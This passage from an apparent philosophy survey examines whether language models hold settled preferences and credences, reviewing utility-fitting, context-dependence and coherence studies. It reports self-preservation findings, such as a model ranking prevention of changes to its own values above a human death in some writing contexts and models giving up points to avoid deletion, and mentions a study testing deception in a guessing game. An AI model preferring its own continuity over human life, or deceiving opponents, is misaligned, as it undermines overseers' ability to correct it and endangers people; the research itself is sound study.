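A set that the process leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. The set containing only 0.1 and 0.9 is a fixed point, although neither number supports itself. The whole range from 0.1 to 0.9 is not a fixed point, because no credence leads to any of the numbers in between. As with Alpha, the right set is not convex.

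This is a serious difficulty for mind-making as a general account. Alpha can settle on either sharpening and stay there, since believing that he is Omega gives him no reason to stop believing it. But if Mara settles on 0.1 or 0.9, she immediately has a reason to move to the other, so her indeterminate state is the only stable one.

The solution works only if the indeterminacy in Mara's credence makes her chances indeterminate too. If it is indeterminate whether her credence is below 0.5, it must also be indeterminate whether she practises hard. But Mara will do a definite amount of practice. If anything short of determinate confidence is enough to worry her, her chance is definitely 0.9, and the indeterminate state undermines itself too. Supervaluation removes the conflict in theory, but it is not clear that a mind whose attitudes have ordinary physical effects could always be in the state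 it describes.

### Twenty questions with a language model

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider what happens when someone asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. The model never commits to one. It produces answers that fit the conversation so far, and each answer reduces the set of objects it could still name. When the questioner gives up, the model names an object that fits all the answers.

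An ideal version of this process has the same arithmetic as Williams's record. Suppose there are ten equally likely objects and four are alive. The model has a 4/10 chance of saying that its object is alive. If it says so, the other six are ruled out, and the remaining four set the chances for its next answer. Each of the ten objects has a 1/10 chance of being the one the model finally names, just as if it had picked an object at the start. A user who sees only one conversation cannot tell whether it did.

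If the user returns to an earlier point in the conversation and regenerates the rest, the model may name a different object each time, whereas a player with an object in mind would always reveal the same one. Even if the software always selects the most likely token, so that the same questions give the same result, different questions could lead to a different object.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) uses the game Twenty Questions as a classroom exercise about how language models work. It likens the model's version of the game to the "surprise version" described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions instead of being chosen at the start.

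Whether the model's answers are consistent is a separate matter from whether it has an object in mind. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of the game in which the model must choose a secret word from a fixed list and loses if it contradicts itself, for instance by accepting a guess that its earlier answers had excluded or rejecting the only word left. These rules check that at least one word fits all the answers. A model could satisfy them without ever choosing a word, just as Alpha can act consistently without having settled in advance who he is.

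A model can commit to an object by writing it down. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it could do this in an internal monologue hidden from the user. Models that reason before answering produce text of this kind, so they can choose an object before the first question. But the choice constrains later answers only if the software keeps the reasoning in the text that the model reads on the next turn. Some systems have discarded earlier reasoning between turns, which leaves the model with only the visible conversation.

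*Lying to Win* (2026) tests whether models deceive their opponents in a guessing game. On every turn the model must state its selected object, its reasoning and its reply in separate fields. After some opening questions have narrowed the possibilities, the experimenters split the game into parallel versions. They can then compare the model's replies with the object it has written down. If the model did not have to name an object, a false denial would be hard to identify, because there may be no object for it to lie about. But this requirement makes the model commit to an object, so the experiment cannot show that the model would have done so otherwise.

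A model that has written nothing down might still lean towards an object. Its internal computations on earlier parts of the conversation feed into later ones, and could make one object much more likely than the rest before any answer reveals it. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as existing "in superposition" and extend the idea to the characters that a chatbot can play, though they don't mean to imply that the model explicitly represents these characters. The set of remaining objects describes what the model could go on to produce.

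The chatbot most resembles Williams's model in how earlier choices restrict later ones. It differs in what was unsettled to begin with. On each sharpening of Alpha's situation, there is an answer to whether he is Omega. With the chatbot, it may be false that it has chosen an object, even if it has told the user that it has. That is more like a gap than like vagueness. The chatbot is also not guaranteed to stay consistent with the record, which is why a benchmark can find contradictions in its answers.

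When the model finally says its object is a cat, it also hasn't made up its mind in the way Alpha does on the mind-making account. The answer becomes part of the conversation and affects what follows, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged. If the user deletes the answer, the commitment disappears too, and in a new conversation the model could again name any object.

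## Whether language models choose consistently across prompts

A language model usually starts fresh in each conversation, so researchers look for settled preferences by asking it the same question in many conversations and comparing the answers. They also vary the wording, the order of the options and the task around the question. Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* quotes Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing, and weak preferences, which are statistical tendencies that appear across many trials but flip under different conditions.

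A weak preference can still be determinate. If a model always picks A when writing a news article and always picks B when writing a school essay, its preference is weak in Paleka's sense, but its choice in each context is settled. Nottingham doubts that utility functions describe models well, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. Randomness alone does little to support this doubt, because a utility model can include noise.

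### How researchers fit utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. Their method has five steps.

1. Write a list of outcomes. Theirs had 500, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact.
2. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to answer with one letter.
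3. Repeat the question with the outcomes in the opposite order, and combine the answers into one choice probability for the pair.
4. Find the utilities that best reproduce these probabilities.
5. Use the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices on pairs held out from the fitting.

Step 4 uses a Thurstone model, which gives every outcome a mean utility μ and a noise term σ. The language model is treated as if, at each choice, it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and picked the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

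P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and each variance σ² is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. With variances of 2, the figure falls to 69%. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs whose fitted means were close or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

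Combining the two orders prevents a bias towards one position from favouring either outcome, but it also hides the bias. A model that always answers "A" gets a choice probability of 50%, the same as a model that is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. The accuracy test in step 5 loses more information, because it counts both a 51% and a 99% tendency to choose an outcome as a preference for it.

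The prompt also gives the model no way to decline. Forced choices had produced a ranking of lives by nationality, but when researchers let GPT-4o choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally. The neutral answer could reflect indifference, a gap in the model's preferences, or training to be tactful, and a forced choice cannot reveal any of these.

A Thurstone model can imitate a gap if only one option improves. Suppose Mara's law and music careers both have a mean of 0, with noise terms of 0.1 for law and 1.3 for music. If a raise lifts law's mean to 0.33, law with the raise beats law without it 99% of the time but beats music only 60% of the time. The model can't imitate a gap when both options improve. If A+ beats A and B+ beats B in 99% of samples, the equation implies that the improved option wins at least 95% of the time in at least one of the cross-comparisons, A+ against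 B or B+ against A, whatever the means and noise terms. This is because a 99% win rate requires a lead of 2.33 standard deviations, and the two cross-comparisons can together be at most √2 times as noisy as the two direct ones, so at least one of them keeps a lead of 1.65 standard deviations. An agent with a true gap would have neither preference, so the equation would fit its choices badly. A list with many small improvements to closely matched outcomes could therefore expose gaps, but one that runs from kayaks to asteroid impacts is much less likely to, because many of its comparisons are easy.

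### Do coherent values emerge with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, chose more decisively, and that a single set of utilities fitted their choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the stamp collector's. Simple linear models could also predict the fitted utilities from a language model's internal activity while it processed an outcome, more accurately for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems in a meaningful sense. A later study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, also found coherent preferences in every model it tested, and these were broadly similar across models.

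But decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness. An agent that is indifferent between hundreds of outcomes has complete preferences without being decisive, and an agent with a gap in its preferences must still pick a letter. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive choices could in principle be arranged at random, so the result on cycles matters more. Random choices would form cycles in 25% of triples. The largest models form far fewer, so their choices are far from random.

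But an agent can have a low rate of cycles even if many of its preferences are unsettled. For example, an agent might sort the 500 outcomes into five groups of 100, always prefer a better group to a worse one, and choose at random within each group because it has no settled ranking there. A cycle can form only when all three outcomes come from the same group. This happens in about 4% of random triples, and a quarter of those form cycles, so the overall rate would be just under 1%.

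The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the same utilities when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter. They asked the questions in seven languages, including English, altered spacing and capitalization, added typos, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". They put the questions after long extracts from software-engineering tasks as well. The fitted utilities correlated highly across all versions, far more than randomly generated rankings did.

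These checks make it unlikely that the broad ranking is an accident of one wording. They are less informative about close comparisons, because a correlation across all the outcomes can stay high even when adjacent outcomes swap ranks. The software extracts were also unrelated to the choice that followed them, so including them tested whether irrelevant text disturbs a preference, not whether the model chooses differently when the choice is part of its task.

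### Changing the task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the deployment context, meaning the task a model is performing when it makes a choice. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models: two sizes of Llama, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the five contexts, the model chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, and the fifth was a neutral prompt with no writing task. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B.

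In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. For each trait, the researchers tested whether a model's choices differed significantly between each pair of contexts. They also ran paraphrase and temperature tests on Llama-3.3-70B.

| What changed for Llama-3.3-70B | Comparisons with a significant shift | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
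| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about as many shifts as the temperature test did. Context had a much larger effect. The share of comparisons that shifted with context was also 37% across all five models, ranging from 15 of 60 for the smaller Llama to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

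These shares measure how often context detectably changed the answers, not by how much. Some of the shifts also concern facts, such as a country's life expectancy, rather than preferences. Context changed the answers in 31% of comparisons on the two factual traits and 40% on the four matters of taste. The difference is clearer in the size of the shifts. The gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and the "Global South" moved by 0.4 places across contexts on factual traits and by 1.9 places on matters of taste.

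Relative to its own average, every model also leaned towards the Global South when writing a video blog and towards the Global North with the neutral prompt. Random variation would not shift five models from different developers in the same direction, so this is good evidence that their choices depend on context in a settled way. The test was less suited to finding indeterminacy, because it kept only the roughly 80% of trials in which the model made the same choice whichever option came first. This excluded any arbitrary picks that followed the order of the options.

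The second experiment fitted utilities again, using 50 outcomes and every possible pair of them. The broad ordering hardly changed between contexts, with a mean rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of outcomes, averaged over the models, changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. The average movement was about 2.5 places out of 50.

Rankings of world events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, were the most stable. Rankings involving animals, human lives and the AI's own future varied more. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of its values above preventing one death there when the context was the school essay. It did so for two regions with the video blog and for none in the other three contexts. Those three included the neutral prompt, so a safety test that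 used only that prompt would have missed this ranking.

Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across contexts than the outcomes' ranks did. Mazeika and colleagues had fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a utility difference of only 2.3a if both countries' curves have the same slope a, so a modest change in fitted utility can alter the rate considerably. Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure, the ratio between two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

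That figure probably overstates the effect of context. Noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Ratios also become unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, which may explain why the most volatile 5% of pairs changed by a factor of 38 or more on average. When the researchers compared lives with large sums of money, the typical change was a factor of about 1.9, which is still too large for a single exchange rate to describe a model in every setting.

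Trhlik and colleagues leave open what changes with the context. A model writing a Reddit post might value the outcomes differently, or it might choose whatever suits a Reddit post. Either way, a model whose choice varies predictably with its task resembles Erna, the polite dinner guest, more than someone who has no settled preference. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported that pairwise preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how, though only for one family of models and in a narrow scenario.

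Some evidence from inside the models also suggests that their choices depend on the prompt in a settled way. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear models on the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which tasks each language model would choose. It found a direction in that activity that tracked the language models' preferences as these shifted from prompt to prompt. The same signal would be unlikely to keep predicting the choices if they were arbitrary.

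### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came close to running the sweetening test on language models. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made each into a seven-step ladder by adding three worse and three better variants, ranging, for example, from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, human reviewers flagged some for revision, and the researchers kept only those whose order GPT-5.5 could recover.

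The models then compared every step with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, 20 times each, ten in each order. A model that chooses step 4 over some outcome should also choose step 5 over that outcome. The main score, called strict monotonicity, is the share of the 3,000 resulting curves in which the model's rate of choosing the ladder outcome never falls from one step to the next. The researchers also counted how many curves showed a statistically significant trend.

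| GPT-5.4 size | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant trend, reasoning off | Significant trend, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The average score across all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. When models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models' values are less coherent than earlier work suggested, that coherence does not simply rise with size, and that reasoning matters more than size. For example, Nano with reasoning did better than Standard without it.

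The conclusion about size does not directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who measured different things across a wider range of models. A larger model's choices could contain fewer cycles on a fixed list of varied outcomes and still respond erratically to small changes in one of those outcomes.

Strict monotonicity is a harsh test in some cases and a lenient one in others. With 20 trials per step, a single different answer moves the rate by 5 percentage points, and one such dip is enough for the whole curve to fail. If a model chose the ladder outcome 99% of the time at every step, independently on each trial, its curve would pass only about 31% of the time. The trials ran at temperature 0, which should make repeated answers vary less than this, so the calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how large it was.

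A completely flat curve, however, always passes. If one outcome is so much better that no step on the ladder changes the choice, the model passes without responding to any improvement. This seems to explain part of Opus 4.6's top score. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never fell, but only 58.0% showed a significant trend, and its average curve was notably flat. GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern. Reasoning raised the first percentage at every model size and lowered the second. Reasoning may have made these models more coherent, but it may also have made their choices more one-sided.

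A gap would also be expected to produce a curve that stays flat as an option improves, provided the model's choices are split. But Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were near 0 or 1, so a large difference in value is the likelier explanation. Strict monotonicity would also be a poor test for split choices. If an agent with a gap chose each option with 50% probability, its curve would have no drops in only about 0.2% of cases, and the score would count its arbitrary picks as incoherence.

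Reversals are harder to explain by a preference gap. Incomplete preferences can still be transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and A+ to A should prefer A+ to B, even if it has gaps elsewhere. A model that reliably chooses A over B and B over A+ therefore seems incoherent. But at temperature 0, a quirk in the wording of each step could lead a model with no preference between the options to pick the same one in all 20 trials, which would look like a firm reversal. Testing several paraphrases of each step would help to distinguish incoherence from arbitrary choice.

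Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on religion and personal freedom, which they suggest is because models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. That is plausible, but the final set contained only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom, so the difference could easily come from those particular ladders.

### Weighing points against threats

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a simple game to test whether models make trade-offs. The model's goal is to maximise its points, and it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version there is no penalty, but choosing 2 earns the model free time. The researchers tested eight models, with 50 samples at each intensity.

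In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, the scenario's intensity had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices. Only five of the 48 combinations met Mikaelson and colleagues' standard for a meaningful trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid deletion but ignored almost everything else. The researchers take the results as evidence that current systems lack unified preferences.

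A model that always picks 3 may have a settled preference, however, since its instructions are to maximise points. The classification also penalises small irregularities, as strict monotonicity does. GPT-4o's rate of choosing its main option varied by 90 percentage points as the threatened restriction on its capabilities grew, but this still counted as a "weak" trade-off because the change was not steady enough. The researchers labelled 45.8% of the combinations unstable, but a model that responds strongly to a threat and wavers near its switching point is very different from one that answers erratically throughout. Noisy but precise utilities would also produce wavering near a switching point.

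### When the form of the question decides

A model may answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes the same action. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated several possible causes. The model might be biased towards the word "no", towards the option printed last, or towards rejecting a proposal, however the rejection is worded. Huang presented 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, independently varying the verb, the order of the options and the labels, in 1.35 million trials.

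The causes differed from model to model. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no". The word accounted for 0.70 and its position for 0.21, though some of the data for this estimate were incomplete. GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had almost no bias on the usual test of reversing the question, but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Reversing the question had hidden this because every yes-no question has an affirmative verdict.

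Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, which gave a graded measure of their stance, θ, from −1 to 1. The form of the question mattered most when θ was close to zero. Huang describes this with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where p is the probability of endorsing one course of action, m is how far the form of the question pushes the answer, and s is how gradually the model switches sides. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model whose stance is exactly 0 endorses the action 88% of the time under one form of the question and 12% under the other. If its stance is 0.8, it endorses the action more than 99% of the time under both.

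This pattern is compatible with either a precise stance distorted by a biased question or a vague stance. One could represent the vagueness by treating the values from θ − m to θ + m as the admissible sharpenings, so that the model determinately favours an action only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so Huang's data cannot show which is correct. But the form of the question pushed a given model in a consistent direction, so much of the apparent wavering disappears once that form is specified.

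Free-text answers were more consistent. When models stated a decision in their own words, two other models classified the answers, and both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of them. The stances identified this way correlated strongly with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Models therefore have fairly strong preferences about many of these dilemmas, even though the answer to a single yes-no question can misrepresent them.

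Other methods give conflicting results even when the questions are about money. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* compared which of two gambles a model chose with the prices it put on them. The answers conflicted, as did those of the people who compared clean-ups of a polluted beach. In every model tested, the inconsistency was lower at the highest reasoning setting but remained substantial. More reasoning should reduce the inconsistency if the model has one underlying preference and calculates badly. What remains could come from further errors, or from separate dispositions for choosing and for pricing.

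### Are models' stated probabilities settled?

There is much less evidence about credences. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models a description of a traveller and asked for the probability that the traveller would fly to each of 300 airports. They repeated each prompt up to 20 times. The most probable destinations soon stopped changing, but the improbable ones varied. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, the 70-billion-parameter Llama named 19 destinations in one answer and 32 across 20 answers, while the 8-billion-parameter version named 29 and 100. The Llama models' answers also differed more from one another than any one model's answers did when the researchers altered the prompt.

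A model in this position resembles the person in Mahtani's sardine example, because its high probabilities look settled while its low ones look picked on a whim. But sampling also adds randomness, and the smaller model may be worse at the task. The researchers rescaled each set of probabilities before analysing it, so the results do not show whether the original numbers were coherent. And when the model gives a probability that some traveller will choose Denver, it might be playing the traveller's role instead of giving its own estimate.

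In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then work out how much weight it would have to give different mistakes for that decision to make sense. If one set of weights explains many decisions, that supports taking the stated probabilities seriously. If none does, the problem could be the probabilities, the weights or how the model combines them. The method starts with a precise number for each probability, so it cannot by itself reveal an imprecise credence. A more direct test would be to ask a model to compare two uncertain events before and after adding slight evidence for one of them.

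### From dependence on context to indeterminacy

The broad rankings, such as saving lives over receiving money and receiving money over going into debt, are strong preferences in Paleka's sense. They persist across translations, labels and writing tasks. Many finer rankings are weak. When the deployment context, the answer word or the position of an option shifts them in a predictable direction, the simplest explanation is that they depend on the prompt in a fixed way.

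Indeterminacy is more plausible when a model's choices remain split after researchers fix the context and account for such biases. Even then, a split could mean indifference or a slight preference with noise. A direct test would take pairs of options that the model chooses equally often and improve each option in turn by an amount that the model reliably notices. It should use several paraphrases, so that researchers don't mistake an effect of wording for a preference. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders would be a good starting point, but researchers would need to pair them with comparison outcomes that are much closer in value.

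Even when a model's preferences depend on context in a settled way, some claims about them can be indeterminate. Mahtani gives the example of a resting heart rate, which is vague because there is no official way to rest. Similarly, how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks a threat to its own values against a human death depends on what it is writing. Trhlik and colleagues found that the neutral prompt produced rankings further from the other contexts than any except Reddit did, which is a reason not to treat it as the official context. If no context has priority, "Claude Sonnet 4.6 prefers the first outcome" is true on some ways of making it precise and false on others, even though the preference is settled within each context. On the gap reading, the claim is false because the preference does not hold in every context. This disagreement matters less if a company uses a model only for one job, such as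 writing news articles, because only the model's choices in that context count.

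## Whether a model's measured choices express preferences that guide it

Consistent choices alone don't establish that a language model has preferences. A thermostat turns the heating on below 18 degrees every time, but few people would say it has a settled preference for warmth. Philosophers disagree about what else having a preference requires, and their theories imply different accounts of when a preference is determinate.

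### Preferences as the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that, roughly, a good explanation must be simple enough compared with its rivals and must predict accurately in a wide enough range of situations, including ones that never happen. A desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of why an apple falls, because gravity is at least as simple and predicts better. But when someone buys a cup of coffee, a desire for coffee explains the purchase well, because an explanation from cell biology would be far more complex and little more accurate.

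Lederman and Mahowald apply this standard to a model that invents the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre in a story. The hypothesis that the model intends the two names to be equivalent explains both the story and the answers the model would give to further questions about Starlight. They add that many other explanations are possible.

Hájek and Smithson defend imprecise credences by appeal to "interpretivism", the view that an agent has the attitudes that best explain its behaviour. Their defence carries over to preferences. If a model prefers A to B on one hypothesis and is indifferent on another that explains its behaviour equally well, neither hypothesis is more accurate. The model determinately prefers A to B only if it does so on every hypothesis that explains its behaviour well enough, so the hypotheses work like sharpenings of a vague term.

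A model's preference is indeterminate only if competing explanations of its choices would remain tied after every possible test. A tie on the evidence collected so far isn't enough, because an explanation must also cover untested situations. For example, several explanations may fit a 60/40 split between two options, but slightly improving one option can reveal differences between them. Simplicity can also break a tie between explanations that predict the same choices.

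*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares interpretationism with dispositionalism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if it is disposed to act as someone with them would. It discusses language agents, which are programs that keep memories and plans as text and use a language model to decide what to do next. One such agent started with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and its behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning that goal. This is an easy case for either theory because the goal was written down. Researchers who infer a preference from a list of forced choices have no such record of it.

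### Preferences as inner states

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representations. In one experiment, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever describing the board to it. They then trained probes, small separate models that read a network's internal activity, to guess whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

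The evidence about action is less clear. Coding agents now break a large job into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of goals, but the goals come from the user's prompt, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that a desire is an inner state with the right content and the right causal role. On this view, a model determinately prefers A to B if it has states that represent A as the better option and these states help to produce its choices. Its behaviour is therefore only indirect evidence of its preferences. A model whose inner states clearly favour A could still choose it only 60% of the time because of a bias towards whichever option is listed first. Another model might pick A every time because of a habit of wording,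 without representing A as better.

Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how words like "belief" and "desire" apply to them. This would be a different kind of indeterminacy from Mara's, because she clearly has preferences and it is unclear only whether she prefers law. It could be indeterminate whether a language model has any preferences at all, even if it chose A every time.

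### Network, persona or conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the models' behaviour. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent. On this view, if a user asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Another reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour.

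A third candidate is the persona, a character the network plays. Most chatbots play a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make them play someone else. The same persona can also appear in many conversations.

| Whose preference it is | When the preference for A over B is settled |
| --- | --- |
| The trained network | It favours A in every context that matters |
| A persona | The network favours A whenever it plays that character |
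| A single conversation | The model would favour A if asked at that point in the conversation |

The same choices can therefore express a determinate preference of one candidate agent but not of another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to rank its own values above preventing a death. This tendency changed with the task, so it is not a settled preference of the network, but it could be a settled preference of the agent in each essay-writing conversation.

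Treating each conversation as a separate agent makes determinate preferences easier to find, but those preferences explain less because they don't predict what the model will do in the next conversation. Researchers can still test them by returning to the same point in a conversation and regenerating the answer many times. A conversation may also begin without a determinate preference and acquire one as the model answers, just as a model may start a game of twenty questions without having chosen an object.

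### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce text prevents them from having coherent preferences across separate conversations.

1. An ideally rational model's probabilities for answers would reflect how likely the answers are to be true, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" would equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?"
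2. A next-word predictor usually spreads its probability over several answers. It then outputs the likeliest one, which is called greedy selection, or draws one at random.
3. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model gives each a probability of 0.4. It gives "A or B" 0.8. Under greedy selection it denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B", which is inconsistent.
4. The same thing can happen when the model states probabilities. Suppose it gives 0.4 to the hypothesis that A is 30% likely and B 40%, 0.3 to the hypothesis that A is 10% likely and B 20%, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that A is 20% likely and B 10%. Its likeliest answers are 30% for A and 40% for B. But the last two hypotheses agree that "A or B" is 30% likely, and together they have a probability of 0.6, so the model answers 30% for "A or B" when it should answer 70%.
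5. A bookmaker can exploit these answers. The model pays $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if A is true and $40 for a similar ticket on B, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30. Whatever happens, it loses $40.
6. Preferences can go wrong in the same way. The model may spread its probability over several complete rankings of three actions, as in the table below.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
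| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Total probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under greedy selection, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, so it is open to the same money pump as the stamp collector. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majority choices can form such a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

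A person who was unsure of the chances in step 4 could avoid the problem by averaging. Their credence in A would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and credences averaged this way are always consistent with one another. Goldstein argues that a next-word predictor instead picks the most likely answer or a random one.

The argument reveals a real weakness, but "never" is too strong. If one ranking has more than half of the probability, greedy selection follows it in every comparison and no cycle can form. Goldstein expects random sampling to make things worse, but the claim that any two rankings are enough to produce a cycle isn't quite right. If two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring options, the model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, but its choices can't form a cycle.

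Goldstein argues that training for accurate prediction discourages models from concentrating their probability on one answer. But developers also train chatbots by rewarding good answers, which can make one answer overwhelmingly likely. Goldstein leaves open how common the incoherence is in choices between actions. Mazeika and colleagues found a low rate of cycles in the largest models, which suggests that the incoherence is rare in broad rankings of outcomes.

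The argument also doesn't apply within a single conversation, as Goldstein acknowledges. Once the model has said it prefers A to B, that answer is part of the text it reads. Of the four rankings in the table, only the first and third fit the answer, so the chance of choosing B over C is 0.4 out of 0.6, or two in three. If the model chooses B, only the first ranking remains, so the model must choose A over C. Williams's record of sharpenings works the same way. A model that updated perfectly on its own answers would never complete the cycle, but real models can fail to update perfectly.

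### Does incoherence imply indeterminacy?

Neither incoherence nor indeterminacy implies the other. The stamp collector's preferences are incoherent but determinate. Mara's are indeterminate, but every weighting of income and enjoyment gives her a coherent ranking.

Goldstein's table can describe an indeterminate agent if the four rankings are the sharpenings of the agent's preferences. Every ranking is transitive, so the agent's preferences determinately don't form a cycle. The cycle comes from letting the majority of sharpenings decide each pair separately. A careful agent with the same unsettled preferences could avoid the cycle by keeping a record of its choices.

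For an interpretationist, though, incoherent behaviour can create indeterminacy. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function fits all three choices, so an interpreter who wants to describe the agent as rational must treat one of them as a mistake. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each fit two of the choices. If nothing else in the agent's behaviour favours one ranking, it is indeterminate which one the agent has. If the incoherence were widespread, it might be better to conclude that the agent has no preferences at all.

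Goldstein leans towards this second conclusion. People's lapses from rationality look like noise or specific biases on top of real desires, whereas a language model just follows its token probabilities, so desires seem unnecessary to explain its choices. But this is like using cell biology to explain why someone buys coffee, rather than saying they want it. Knowing that the model outputs the most likely answer doesn't let us predict its choice until we know which answer is most likely, and finding that out normally means running the network. A short list of utilities that predicts thousands of choices is a much simpler explanation. It is not yet clear whether such a list predicts anything besides answers to more questions of the same kind.

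### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether measured preferences guide behaviour in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes in four areas: saving lives in different countries, saving followers of different religions, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

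The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promises.

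| What the prompts compared | How often the first version won |
| --- | --- |
| A preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% |
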